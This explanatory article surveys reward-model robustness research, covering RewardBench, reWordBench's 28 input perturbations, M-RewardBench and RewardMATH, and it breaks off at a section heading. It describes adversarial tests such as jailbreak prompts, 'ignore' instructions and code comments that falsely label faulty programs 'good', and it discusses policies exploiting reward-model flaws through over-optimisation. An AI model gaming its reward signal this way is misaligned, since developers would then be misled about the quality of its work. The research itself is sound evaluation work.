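# Robustness of language-model reward models across newer and domain-specific benchmarks

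## What a reward model does and what it means for one to be robust

A reward model scores answers to prompts, in place of a person's judgment or a factual check. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use reward models in the later stages of training, when a language model writes fluently but does not yet reliably write what users want. No one has a formula for a helpful answer, and no team of people could read every answer that a training run produces. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments or factual checks, train a reward model on them, and use it to score other answers. The language model that learns from the scores, or whose answers are selected using them, is called the *policy*.

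A reward model is useful only if its scores are right for answers that nobody has checked. By early 2025, the leading reward models picked the better of two answers about 95% of the time on RewardBench, the first standard test of such models. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reworded that test's prompts and answers without changing which answer was better, and top-ranked models became much less accurate. Researchers call this a lack of robustness, but they use the word "robustness" for at least three properties. To distinguish them, one needs to know how reward models learn and how developers use them.

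### Learning a score from pairs

Developers usually train a reward model on prompts that each have a *chosen* answer and a *rejected* one. The labels come from human annotators, other language models, or automatic checks such as comparison with the known solution to a mathematics problem. To build the model, developers typically copy an existing language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number $r(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$.

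A statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers with choices. It gives the probability that the chosen answer $y_c$ beats the rejected answer $y_r$ as

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))}}$$

The second form follows from the first on dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(x,y_c)}$. This probability is the reward model's *confidence* that the chosen answer is the better one. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows step by step, amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

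$$L = -\log P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point and to 0.05 when it leads by three, and it rises to 3.05 when the chosen answer trails by three. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has size $1 - P$, so training pushes the scores about twenty times as hard when the chosen answer trails by three points as when it leads by three.

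The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, and each training comparison is between answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score for one prompt and 5 to every score for another would therefore change nothing. This means that a reward of 2.0 tells us little on its own, and an answer that scores 2.0 on one question may not be better than one that scores 1.0 on another.

Many researchers have tried to improve on this loss, with little success. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained the same 27-billion-parameter model with seven alternative losses. None matched the plain Bradley-Terry loss in average score on RewardBench, though two came within 0.2 points. Most of the improvement in the scores described below came from better training pairs.

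### Two uses of the scores

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The cycle repeats over many batches. Since the policy could drift into strange text that happens to score well, developers hold it near its starting point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write the task as

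$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\hat r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)] \le K$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_0$ the policy before training, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities that $\pi$ assigns to answers have moved from those of $\pi_0$. The budget $K$ limits the total movement. In practice developers often subtract a penalty for divergence from the reward instead of fixing a hard limit.

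Best-of-N selection does not change the policy. The policy generates N answers to the same prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Only the top-scoring answer matters, so an error that shifts all N scores by the same amount does no harm. Reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the gaps between scores, so errors that don't change the order can still affect it.

### Kinds of reward model

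The model described so far is *discriminative*, meaning that it outputs only a number for each answer. A *generative* reward model is a language model that gives its verdict in text. Its prompt typically contains a question, two answers, and instructions to compare them, explain the comparison and finish with the letter of the better answer. A person can then inspect the written reasoning behind the verdict. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but one can still score each answer by how much more probable it became during training.

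Sources disagree on whether generative reward models are more robust than discriminative ones. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that generative models generalise better to unfamiliar data, while Lambert's book says they score lower than discriminative models on reward-model benchmarks. Results collected in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) give some support to each side. OpenAI's GPT-4o, used as a generative judge, scored 86.7% on RewardBench, against 95.1% for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a discriminative model. On six other benchmarks, GPT-4o scored higher on three and lower on three.

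Reward models also differ in how much of an answer they score at once. An *outcome* reward model scores a whole solution. A *process* reward model scores each step, so it can identify the step where a proof goes wrong. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes uses in mathematics, code, robotics and other fields. Ranking complete solutions with a process model requires combining the step scores, for instance by taking their average or minimum. Some authors use "outcome reward model" more narrowly, for a model that learns from correct and incorrect solutions to predict, at every token, whether the final answer will be right.

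### RewardBench and the climb past 95%

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, assembled 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, in four categories.

| Category | Pairs | Chosen answer against rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A thorough answer against a clearly weaker one, mostly from a less capable model |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Two answers of similar polish, where the rejected one often responds to a slightly different prompt |
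| Safety | 740 | A refusal of a harmful request against compliance; for 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, an answer against a refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code against code with a bug, in six programming languages; a correct mathematical solution against a wrong one |

A reward model scores the two answers separately and is correct if the chosen answer gets the higher score. Accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, regardless of the size of the gap between the scores, and random guessing yields 50%. Later leaderboards report a score that weights each category equally, so a Chat pair counts on average four times as much as a Reasoning pair.

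The best model in the 2024 paper, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0. That score includes a fifth section of older preference test sets, counted at half weight. On the four categories alone, the model scored 90.8, which is the figure to compare with later results. It scored 76.8% on Chat Hard and above 92% on each of the other three categories.

By October 2024 Liu and colleagues had reached 93.8 with a model trained on only about 80,000 filtered pairs. The whole gain over ArmoRM came from Chat Hard, where the new model reached 91.4%. It scored slightly lower in the other three categories. The RewardBench team then pointed out that about 5,000 of the training prompts seemed to overlap with the test, which could have inflated the score. When Liu and colleagues removed those pairs and retrained, the score rose to 94.3. They suspected that the preferences in the deleted pairs conflicted with the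 benchmark's labels. Further filtering brought an unreleased version to 96.8, and they wrote that they could not tell whether such scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

Other groups built on the same material, and their models LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 95.0 and 95.1 on RewardBench. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that 16 of the top 20 RewardBench models shared a base model or had very similar training data, so their results were far from independent. Across 31 open models, they also found that a rise in RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably come with higher scores on other benchmarks. Their own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 26 million curated pairs, scored 96.4 on RewardBench.

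The new model scored 1.3 points higher than INF-ORM on RewardBench, but it averaged 84.0 to INF-ORM's 70.2 on the six other benchmarks in the same comparison. Two reward models can therefore both score above 95% on RewardBench even when one is much weaker across other benchmarks.

### Three properties under one name

A robust reward model should rank two answers in the same order after someone rewords the prompt and answers, adds typing errors, or changes the layout, as long as the better answer remains better. Wu and colleagues test for this. They look at the order instead of the scores because some changes might justify a lower score. Quotation marks around an answer, for example, preserve its meaning but arguably worsen its style. But if both answers get the same quotation marks, that doesn't justify changing their order.

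Rewording can substantially lower a chosen answer's reward without changing accuracy. Suppose the chosen answer has a reward of 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1.0, which gives a confidence of $1/(1 + e^{-1.0})$, or 0.73. If rewording lowers the chosen answer's reward to 1.3, confidence falls to 0.57, but the order holds and accuracy does not change. If the reward falls to 0.9 instead, confidence drops to 0.48 and the order reverses, so the item counts as an error. Accuracy is therefore unaffected by the first 0.7 of the 1.1 drop. Best-of-N selection between these two answers would also be unaffected by the drop to 1.3, but in reinforcement learning the chosen answer would already have lost most of its advantage.

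The *drop under perturbation* is the accuracy on the original items minus the accuracy on the same items after the change. It can also understate how many pairs changed order, because reversals from right to wrong and from wrong to right offset each other. If a model ranks 95 of 100 pairs correctly, and a rewording makes it get 15 of those wrong and 2 of the other 5 right, the drop is 13 points although 17 pairs changed order.

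**Accuracy on new material.** A reward model may rank responses the same way under every rewording of familiar items and still fail on new prompts, or in a field such as law that its training data barely covered. Testing for this requires a second benchmark with different items. A lower score on that benchmark is harder to interpret than a drop under perturbation, because its items have no counterparts on the first. The new questions may be more difficult or their labels less reliable, and either could lower the score even if the model had not overfitted to the old ones.

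**Guidance under optimisation.** Benchmarks contain fixed answers, most of them from models that never trained against the reward model under test. A policy in training keeps moving towards whatever scores highly, including kinds of answers that no benchmark contains. For the reward model to remain a good guide, true quality needs to rise with the score. In over-optimisation, the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, training a proxy on its labels, and tracking both scores as they optimised against the proxy. Using a similar setup, Aouad and colleagues link the point at which gains run out to the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

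A reward model can be robust in one of these respects but not in another. If a model always favoured the longer answer, typing errors would barely change its scores, but it would be wrong whenever the shorter answer was right, and a policy trained on it would learn to write needlessly long answers. Another model could be right on nearly all new items and still overrate one rare kind of bad answer. That flaw might lower its benchmark score by a fraction of a point, yet optimising a policy against the model could make such answers common.

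### Why raw scores do not subtract

Much of the evidence on new material consists of one model's scores on two benchmarks, and the tempting step is to subtract one from the other. That goes wrong first of all because guessing earns different amounts. With two answers to choose from, the chance level is 50%; with four it is 25%, and with ten 10%. A simple correction expresses accuracy $a$ as the share of the distance from the chance level $c$ to perfection that the model has covered:

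$$\frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

After correcting for chance, an accuracy of 75% becomes 0.50 when there are two answers and 0.67 when there are four. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0 with two answers and 0.33 with four.

The correction adjusts the bottom of the scale but not the top. On some of the older preference test sets, according to Lambert and colleagues, disagreement among annotators limits accuracy to between 60% and 70%, so a model that scores well below 100% on them may have little room to improve. The correction also does not account for the greater difficulty of picking one answer out of many than one out of two, even when a model judges pairs equally well. To pick the best of four answers, a reward model must rank it above the other three. If it is right on 95% of pairs and its errors are independent, it succeeds with probability $0.95^3$, or 86%. With ten answers, it must get nine comparisons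 right, and the probability falls to $0.95^9$, or 63%.

| Answers per prompt | Chance level | Accuracy if errors are independent | Same, corrected for chance | Possible range with dependent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 95% | 0.90 | 95% |
| 4 | 25% | 86% | 0.81 | 85–95% |
| 10 | 10% | 63% | 0.59 | 55–95% |

Errors are not independent, because the same score for the correct answer enters every comparison. If that score is too low, the answer is likely to lose to several rivals at once. If a model scored answers at random, the correct answer would beat all three rivals one time in four, not the one time in eight that independence would imply. The figures of 86% and 63% assume independence, so they are only a baseline. The last column of the table gives the lower and upper limits. With three comparisons and a 5% error rate in each, the model gets 15% of items wrong at the lower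 limit, where errors never fall on the same item, and 5% wrong at the upper limit, where they always do.

These limits assume that the pairs are as easy as before, so we can use them to judge how much of a real drop in scores could come from adding answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports scores about 20 points lower on its new benchmark than on the original. Most of the new benchmark has four answers per prompt. For a model that scores 95% with two answers, increasing the number to four could account for at most ten of those points.

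## reWordBench: RewardBench with its inputs reworded

Testing a model on two versions of the same items avoids most of these problems, because the number of answers and the chance level stay fixed and every changed item has an original to compare it with. Wu and colleagues, at Meta and MIT, built reWordBench by altering RewardBench's prompts and answers in 28 ways. They tested ten leading reward models before and after each change.

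### The criterion and the 28 changes

The criterion is that the order of the two answers must survive the change. If $\tilde x$, $\tilde y_c$ and $\tilde y_r$ are the changed prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer, a robust reward model should satisfy

$$r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r) \iff r(\tilde x,\tilde y_c) > r(\tilde x,\tilde y_r)$$

A reward model also breaks this rule if it switches its preference from the wrong answer to the right one, although the main measure, the drop in accuracy, counts this as a gain.

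Nine *controlled* changes come from fixed templates. Five of them add clutter: ten quotation marks on each side of a text, spaces around punctuation, a random Twitter handle, a random web link, or empty phrases such as "and true is true". Two insert the chosen answer into the prompt, before or after the question, along with an instruction to ignore it. Two encode the prompt with a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, by 13 places in Rot-13 and two in Rot-2. The prompt explains the cipher, and the answers stay in plain English.

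Ten *natural* changes imitate noise that might occur in a reward model's inputs in everyday use. In one, the language model Llama-3-70B paraphrases the prompt and both answers. Another translates the text into Spanish and back five times, and a third reads it aloud by computer and transcribes the recording. A fourth replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which can happen when software scans printed text. Five introduce typing errors into 30% or 50% of the words, and one deletes a single word. Wu and colleagues did not apply the natural changes to mathematics or code.

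One RewardBench item asks for two ocean animals. The chosen answer names two, and the rejected answer gives a general list of three. The table shows how two of the natural changes alter the prompt and the chosen answer. These changes alter the rejected answer in the same way.

| Version | Prompt | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Name two animal species that live in the ocean. | Dolphin and shark. |
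| Paraphrase | Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea. | Shark and dolphin. |
| Typing errors | Name two animal species that live on the pcean. | Dolphin anw shark. |

Nine *targeted* changes each apply to one subject. Four alter Python code. One of these shortens the programs by renaming variables and removing spaces, and another adds the comment `# bad` to every line of both answers. A third, more adversarial change labels the correct program's lines `# bad` and the faulty program's lines `# good`. The fourth appends each program to the other, but the appended lines never run because every program ends in a return statement. The one change for mathematics swaps how the two answers present their final result. The four safety changes wrap a harmful request in a "jailbreak", a prompt that people wrote to get chatbots to break their rules. The reward model should still score the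 refusal higher than the other answer.

### Results for ten models

Wu and colleagues started with the ten highest-ranked discriminative models on the RewardBench leaderboard of 2 December 2024. They kept only the newest version of each, which left seven models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. Only three of the ten highest-ranked generative models were publicly available, one with 8 billion parameters and two with 70 billion.

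Simple averages of reWordBench's per-model results give a drop of 9 points for the controlled changes, 10 for the natural ones and 19 for the targeted ones. The table breaks these down, with gains shown as negative drops.

| Change | Mean drop (points) | Smallest to largest drop | Models below 50% afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Controlled** | | | |
| Quotation marks | 0 | −4 to 2 | 0 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 |
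| Twitter handle or web link | 0 | −9 to 2 | 0 |
| Empty phrases | 2 | −13 to 7 | 0 |
| Chosen answer before the question, "ignore" | 17 | 3 to 43 | 1 |
| Chosen answer after the question, "ignore" | 11 | −1 to 29 | 0 |
| Rot-13 cipher | 22 | 5 to 64 | 1 |
| Rot-2 cipher | 26 | 7 to 73 | 1 |
| **Natural** | | | |
| Paraphrase | 12 | 8 to 16 | 0 |
| Translation to Spanish and back | 14 | 5 to 21 | 0 |
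| Speech and transcription | 12 | 3 to 19 | 0 |
| Lookalike letters | 30 | 20 to 39 | 0 |
| Typing errors (five kinds) | 5 | −6 to 19 | 0 |
| One word deleted | 2 | −1 to 4 | 0 |
| **Targeted** | | | |
| Shortened code | 5 | −3 to 18 | 0 |
| `# bad` on both programs | 2 | −22 to 20 | 0 |
| `# bad` on correct, `# good` on faulty program | 59 | 35 to 86 | 8 |
| Each program appended to the other | 48 | 17 to 78 | 7 |
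| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 11 | −1 to 23 | 0 |
| Jailbreak prompts (four) | 12 | −15 to 82 | 3 |

The drops in accuracy are very uneven. Quotation marks, spaces, handles, links and empty phrases barely affect average accuracy, even though these changes are the most certain to preserve meaning. Nearly all of the controlled family's average drop comes from the two "ignore" templates and the two ciphers. The targeted family's high average drop depends on two hostile changes to code. Without them, it would be 9 points, about the same as for the other families.

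Accuracy below 50% means that a change made the model favour the wrong answer more often than the right one. This happened in 23 of the 280 combinations of model and change. Fifteen of those involved the two hostile code changes, and none involved a natural change. The accuracy of GRM-Llama3.2-3B, a discriminative model, fell from 96% to 10% when comments called the correct program bad and the faulty one good. It was still 90% when both programs carried the comment `# bad`, so the drop came mainly from the model treating the comments as evidence of quality, not from the extra text.

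One jailbreak prompt made seven of the ten models more accurate, perhaps because an obvious attempt at manipulation makes refusal look more clearly right. Another lowered the accuracy of the generative model Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B from 91% to 8%, so it nearly always preferred the harmful answer.

Neither discriminative nor generative reward models were clearly more robust, and paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both by 12 points on average. The published version, from November 2025, added GPT-4o as an eleventh model. GPT-4o lost about 6 points on average under the natural changes, but it also started lower, at 85%, and its accuracy still fell from 99% to 45% when each response contained both programs, one after the other.

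Wu and colleagues also found that some input changes shifted the rewards substantially but barely affected accuracy, so they regard the accuracy drops as a lower bound on the problem. *Reward Auditor* (2025) later examined whether reward models remain suitable when real-world conditions perturb their inputs.

### Two suspicious baselines and a change of leader

Two models did surprisingly badly on the original items. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 79%, and QRM-Llama3.1-8B scored 71%, with only 55% on mathematics. Yet *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists them as 4th and 12th on the RewardBench leaderboard of September 2025. Wu and colleagues average over items, whereas the leaderboard weights categories equally. This difference cannot explain the gap for the Skywork model, because the model scored 83% on the chat and safety pairs together and 80% on Python,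 far below the 94.3 its developers reported.

An error in running the models is a plausible cause. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* lists faulty implementations and wrong chat templates (the markers that show where a prompt ends and an answer begins) among the reasons scores vary. QRM's results under perturbation were also strange. Its accuracy rose by 9 points when each text ended in a random Twitter handle, and by 22 when every line of code carried the comment `# bad`. Those gains also count as failures under the strict criterion. Leaving out both models changes the family averages only slightly, to 10, 10 and 21 points, so the main result does not depend on them.

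Rankings changed as well as scores. The discriminative model with the highest accuracy on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. That model varied because each change applies to a particular set of items. For example, internlm2-20b-reward led on the whole benchmark, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 led on chat and safety together. Three of the 18 cases depend on how one treats a tie for first place on Python, since one of the tied models also led after the change. Other cases were very close, such as translation into Spanish and back, after which the former leader scored 75.3% and the new one 75.8%. The leader stayed the same under all five kinds of typing error. The count is good evidence that small differences at the top of RewardBench mean little, and weaker evidence that the models' true order is very different.

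### Boxed answers in mathematics

The drop in mathematics comes from a formatting difference in RewardBench. In every mathematics pair, the chosen solution gave its final answer in a box, made with LaTeX's `\boxed` command, while the rejected solution gave it under the header "# Answer". A reward model could therefore score 100% by preferring boxed answers, without checking any mathematics.

Wu and colleagues suspected that models had picked up this cue, so they swapped the two formats and left the reasoning unchanged. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from 95.3% to 72.7%, the largest drop of the ten and the one the paper's introduction gives as "from above 95% to 73%". The average drop was 11 points, though internlm2-20b-reward rose from 94.0% to 94.9%. The raw rewards are consistent with this explanation, since chosen solutions lost reward when their box was removed and rejected solutions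 gained reward when one was added.

The 23-point fall still does not mean that the original score was 23 points too high. Suppose that a correct solution leads by $m$ points on content alone and that a box is worth $b$ points more than a header. The chosen solution then leads by $m + b$ in the original and by $m - b$ after the swap. The model gets the original right if $m > -b$ and the swapped version right if $m > b$, so the drop is the share of items with

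$$-b < m \le b$$

These items inflated the original score only where $m$ is zero or negative, since the model was then right only because of the box. Where $m$ is positive, the model would have been right if both solutions had used the same format, and the swap caused its error. On this simple account, accuracy with equal formats is between 72.7% and 95.3%.

The swap may also leave other cues in place. In the example Wu and colleagues give, the chosen solution keeps its typeset equations, while the rejected one is short prose. The 72.7% may therefore still partly reflect style. Criticism of the same items partly motivated RewardMATH, a later benchmark.

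### A flaw of RewardBench or of the models?

In mathematics, the benchmark and the models are both at fault, because format perfectly predicted the label and most of the models gave weight to format. Training aimed at RewardBench cannot be the only source of that preference, because GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, fell from 79% to 59% under the same swap. Boxed final answers are common in published solutions to competition problems, so a language model could learn to associate them with correctness before being trained to judge.

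The labels in the code comments reveal a weakness of the models alone. RewardBench's original programs have no such labels, so models could not have learned to trust them from the benchmark or scored higher on it by doing so.

Paraphrase is the most important case because it is mild and applies to ordinary conversation. Leading models' scores may have dropped under paraphrase because the models had memorised RewardBench's prompts or adapted to its wording. But memorised training pairs cannot be the main reason for the 16-point drop of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the largest of the ten models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that the model's developers removed the pairs that overlapped with RewardBench before training it.

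Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on HelpSteer2, a collection of rated conversations, as a baseline for their remedy of training on paraphrases. This model had no history on the leaderboard, but paraphrase still lowered its accuracy by 5.0 points on Chat, 6.6 on Chat Hard and 11.8 on Safety. The average drop, weighted by the number of pairs, was about 9 points, compared with 12 for the ten leading models. The comparison is rough because the baseline started from lower accuracy and so had less accuracy to lose, but it suggests that most of the paraphrase drop would occur even in models that nobody had tuned to do well on RewardBench.

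### Whether the changes preserve meaning

A drop in accuracy shows brittleness only if the chosen answer is still better after the change. It almost certainly is for the controlled clutter, but this is in doubt for several natural changes. For example, translation into Spanish and back turned the instruction "Name two animal species" into the statement "It names two animal species", and transcription turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark".

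Wu and colleagues concede that the natural changes do not always preserve meaning exactly, but reply that reward models will encounter such noise in practice. They told Llama-3-70B to keep the meaning completely the same. For translation, transcription and word deletion, they used a program that rates the similarity of two sentences, and generated a new version whenever the rating fell below 0.7. They also looked through the results by hand. Some real changes of meaning still got through, since the two garbled examples come from their own tables. The study does not report how often people who see a changed pair still pick the chosen answer, so it is unclear how many of the 12 to 14 points a perfect judge would also lose.

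If the chosen answer was better mainly because it was better written, a strong language model that paraphrases both answers may remove the difference in quality. This might help explain why clean paraphrases reduce accuracy more than twice as much as typing errors in a third or half of the words. Another possible explanation is that reward models rely on particular words and phrases, which they can detect even when misspelt.

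Paraphrasing did less damage in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow an individual user's preferences. When a language model rewrote every answer, the reward models' preferences persisted. The chosen answers in this benchmark meet requirements specific to the user, which rewording is unlikely to erase. *Personalized RewardBench* also reworded only the answers, while reWordBench reworded the prompts too.

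The ciphers preserve meaning only for a reader who can decode them. A model that cannot must judge two answers to a question it cannot read, so its errors reflect a limit of ability and are weak evidence of sensitivity to wording. Wu and colleagues included Rot-2 because it is much rarer in ordinary text than Rot-13, so a larger drop on Rot-2 would suggest memorised decoding. The average drop was 4 points larger, but the Rot-2 prompt printed in their appendix wrongly describes a shift of 13 letters, although its worked example uses the correct shift of two. This error may account for some of the difference.

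Replacing letters with lookalike characters lowered average accuracy to 57%, close to guessing, even though a person sees the same sentence. Developers could prevent much of this drop by converting the characters back before scoring.

### Whether the changes are too hostile

Few users label correct code as bad or paste a program after its own return statement. Wu and colleagues accept that some changes are "somewhat adversarial", meaning designed to mislead. But they point out that people wrote all the changes by hand, without searching for any particular model's weaknesses, and expect an automatic search would find changes that do more harm. They also included gentler versions, such as the one that puts `# bad` on both programs.

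The strength of the objection depends on how the reward model is used. For ranking ordinary answers from existing models, the drops of 48 or 59 points under hostile changes exaggerate the risk, and the 5-point drop from typing errors is more relevant. The hostile changes are more informative for reinforcement learning, because if a comment such as `# good` raises the reward of faulty code, a policy that happens to write it will learn to write it more often. The experiment identifies a weakness that training could exploit, but it doesn't show that this happens, because no policy was trained against these models.

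The "ignore" templates are harder to defend as tests of robustness because they place the chosen answer in the prompt and tell the model to disregard it. A response that repeats that answer could look like a failure to follow the instruction, so scoring it lower isn't clearly a mistake. Some models were much more affected than others. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B fell from 87% to 44% when the answer came before the question, while Self-taught-evaluator lost only 5 points.

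*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a later paper by another team, reproduced reWordBench to compare training methods on models built from Gemma and Qwen, two families of open language models.

### The same items in 23 languages

Months before reWordBench, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) created *M-RewardBench* by translating RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate. They removed items that depend on English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon", and some coding tasks that translate badly, leaving 2,869 pairs per language. They also added a task on judging translations, but it has no English original, so it can't be used to measure a drop from English.

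All the models tested did worse on average in the other languages than in English. Generative models lost 3 points on average and at most 6. Discriminative models and models that score answers through direct preference optimisation lost more than 8 on average and up to 13. For the ten best models on the translated benchmark, accuracy fell by about 6 points on each of Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, but only about 2 on Reasoning, where much of an answer is code or mathematical notation.

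Individual models differed widely in Chat, where GPT-4 Turbo lost under 2 points and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B lost 21. URM's overall score ranged from 80% in Spanish to 64% in Hebrew, while GPT-4 Turbo's stayed between 82% and 85% in every language. URM also lost 11 points under paraphrase in reWordBench. Filtering removed 62 of the 358 Chat pairs, so if the English scores cover the full set, a small part of the Chat drop could come from the change of items.

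In M-RewardBench there was a gap between generative and discriminative models, but in reWordBench the two types did about equally badly. The choice of models may explain the difference. The leading generative models in M-RewardBench were general-purpose systems such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, which had learned from text in many languages and were mostly much larger than the discriminative ones. The three generative models in reWordBench were specialised judges. A model's size and training data may therefore matter more here than whether it outputs a number or a verdict in text.

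Gureja and colleagues also had people check the labels, which makes the drops they found easier to interpret. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish judged a sample of the translated pairs. They agreed with the original labels on 80% to 87% of pairs at first, and on 94% to 98% after filtering and revision. The later figures are not fully independent, because the researchers discussed most of the disagreements with the annotators before updating the labels. In those cases, the annotators had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. Accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower with a weaker translation system, so imperfect translation probably accounts for some of the remaining drop.

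Models' English scores still correlated strongly with their multilingual scores (0.92). Gemma 2 9B had a higher average than Llama 3 70B, but on individual items Llama 3 70B more often chose the same answer in another language as in English.

A drop in score after translation may reflect a model's weak grasp of the language rather than brittleness in the narrow sense. If so, multilingual training should reduce the drop, and later results are consistent with this. *mR3* (2025) reports that a 49-billion-parameter multilingual reward model from the Nemotron family scored 89.6% on the English RewardBench and 89.0% on M-RewardBench.

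## RewardMATH: one correct solution among ten

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* that high scores on RewardBench's mathematics items were poor evidence of mathematical judgment. By 2024, several reward models scored about 95% or more on these items. The items should be among RewardBench's most trustworthy, because a competition mathematics solution ends in a number or formula that is either right or wrong. This mostly avoids the doubt that a paraphrase or translation always leaves about whether the better answer is still better. Kim, Kang and colleagues instead built RewardMATH, a benchmark in which a reward model has to find one correct solution among ten.

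### What was wrong with the old items

RewardBench's mathematics problems come from MATH500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems. People wrote the chosen solutions, and a version of GPT-4 not trained on human feedback wrote the rejected ones. The two kinds of solution look different because people skip steps they can do in their heads.

One problem asks for the smallest positive integer $k$ that makes $240k$ a perfect cube. The human solution factors 240 and concludes in two lines that $k = 2^2 \cdot 3^2 \cdot 5^2 = 900$. The rejected solution goes through eight numbered steps in the first person and arrives at 225. A reward model that preferred short solutions would get this item right without doing any arithmetic. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in a follow-up study, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, that the human solutions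 averaged 219 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), compared with 407 for machine-written ones.

Each problem also had only one wrong solution, so a reward model might catch that error and miss many others. Kim and colleagues add that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, the dataset behind these items, were incorrect.

### How RewardMATH works

RewardMATH uses the MATH500 problems but replaces their solutions. A model from the GPT-4 family rewrote each human solution step by step, keeping the right answer but making the text look more like other machine-written solutions. Various language models then attempted the problems, and Kim and colleagues kept nine attempts per problem that reached a wrong answer. The published scores are all consistent with 483 problems, so the benchmark seems to omit 17 of the original 500.

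The 2025 study includes a test of the same design, and reward models score almost the same on it as on RewardMATH. Eleven models wrote its wrong solutions, ranging from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet to small models such as WizardMath-7B. None wrote more than 13% of them. For the $240k$ problem, the study's examples of wrong answers are 120, 225 and 3. The rewriting does not always remove the difference in length, since GPT-4o's version of the correct solution to this problem is still two lines long.

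The reward model scores all ten solutions separately and gets the item right only if the correct one scores highest. Because a single incorrect solution with a higher score is enough to fail the item, Kim and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for each item where the correct solution ranks first, 1/2 where it ranks second, 1/3 where it ranks third and so on. Random guessing would average 0.29.

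### Scores and rankings

The table shows nine discriminative reward models from the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues. The middle column shows results on an intermediate test, which pairs a rewritten correct solution with only one wrong solution from a randomly chosen model.

| Reward model | RewardBench mathematics | Rewritten correct solution against one wrong | Rewritten correct solution against nine wrong |
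|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7 | 67.5 | 20.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 97.8 | 68.9 | 20.1 |
| InternLM2-20B-reward | 95.1 | 74.1 | 34.0 |
| Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 95.1 | 50.6 | 7.0 |
| InternLM2-7B-reward | 94.9 | 75.1 | 37.3 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 89.3 | 68.9 | 24.4 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 79.9 | 62.6 | 17.0 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 66.9 | 42.8 | 5.0 |
| Beaver-7B-v2.0 | 60.4 | 48.0 | 7.2 |
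| *Mean* | 86.5 | 62.1 | 19.2 |
| *Chance level* | 50 | 50 | 10 |

InternLM2-7B rose from fifth place to first, and ArmoRM fell from first to fourth. Oasst, which has only 1.4 billion parameters, fell from a tie for third place to eighth. Kim and colleagues point out that Oasst fell below Beaver, which had come last on RewardBench, but the two differed by only one problem (34 correct against 35), and both did worse than guessing. The more telling result is that a model that scored 95% on one mathematics test scored below chance on another.

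Generative reward models also did poorly. *AceMath* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reproduces scores from the original paper, in which GPT-4o fell from 72.5% to 26.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 70.7% to 15.3%. Most others scored close to zero, partly because many of them gave all ten solutions the same rating, and a tie for first place does not count as correct.

### How much of the fall comes from the format

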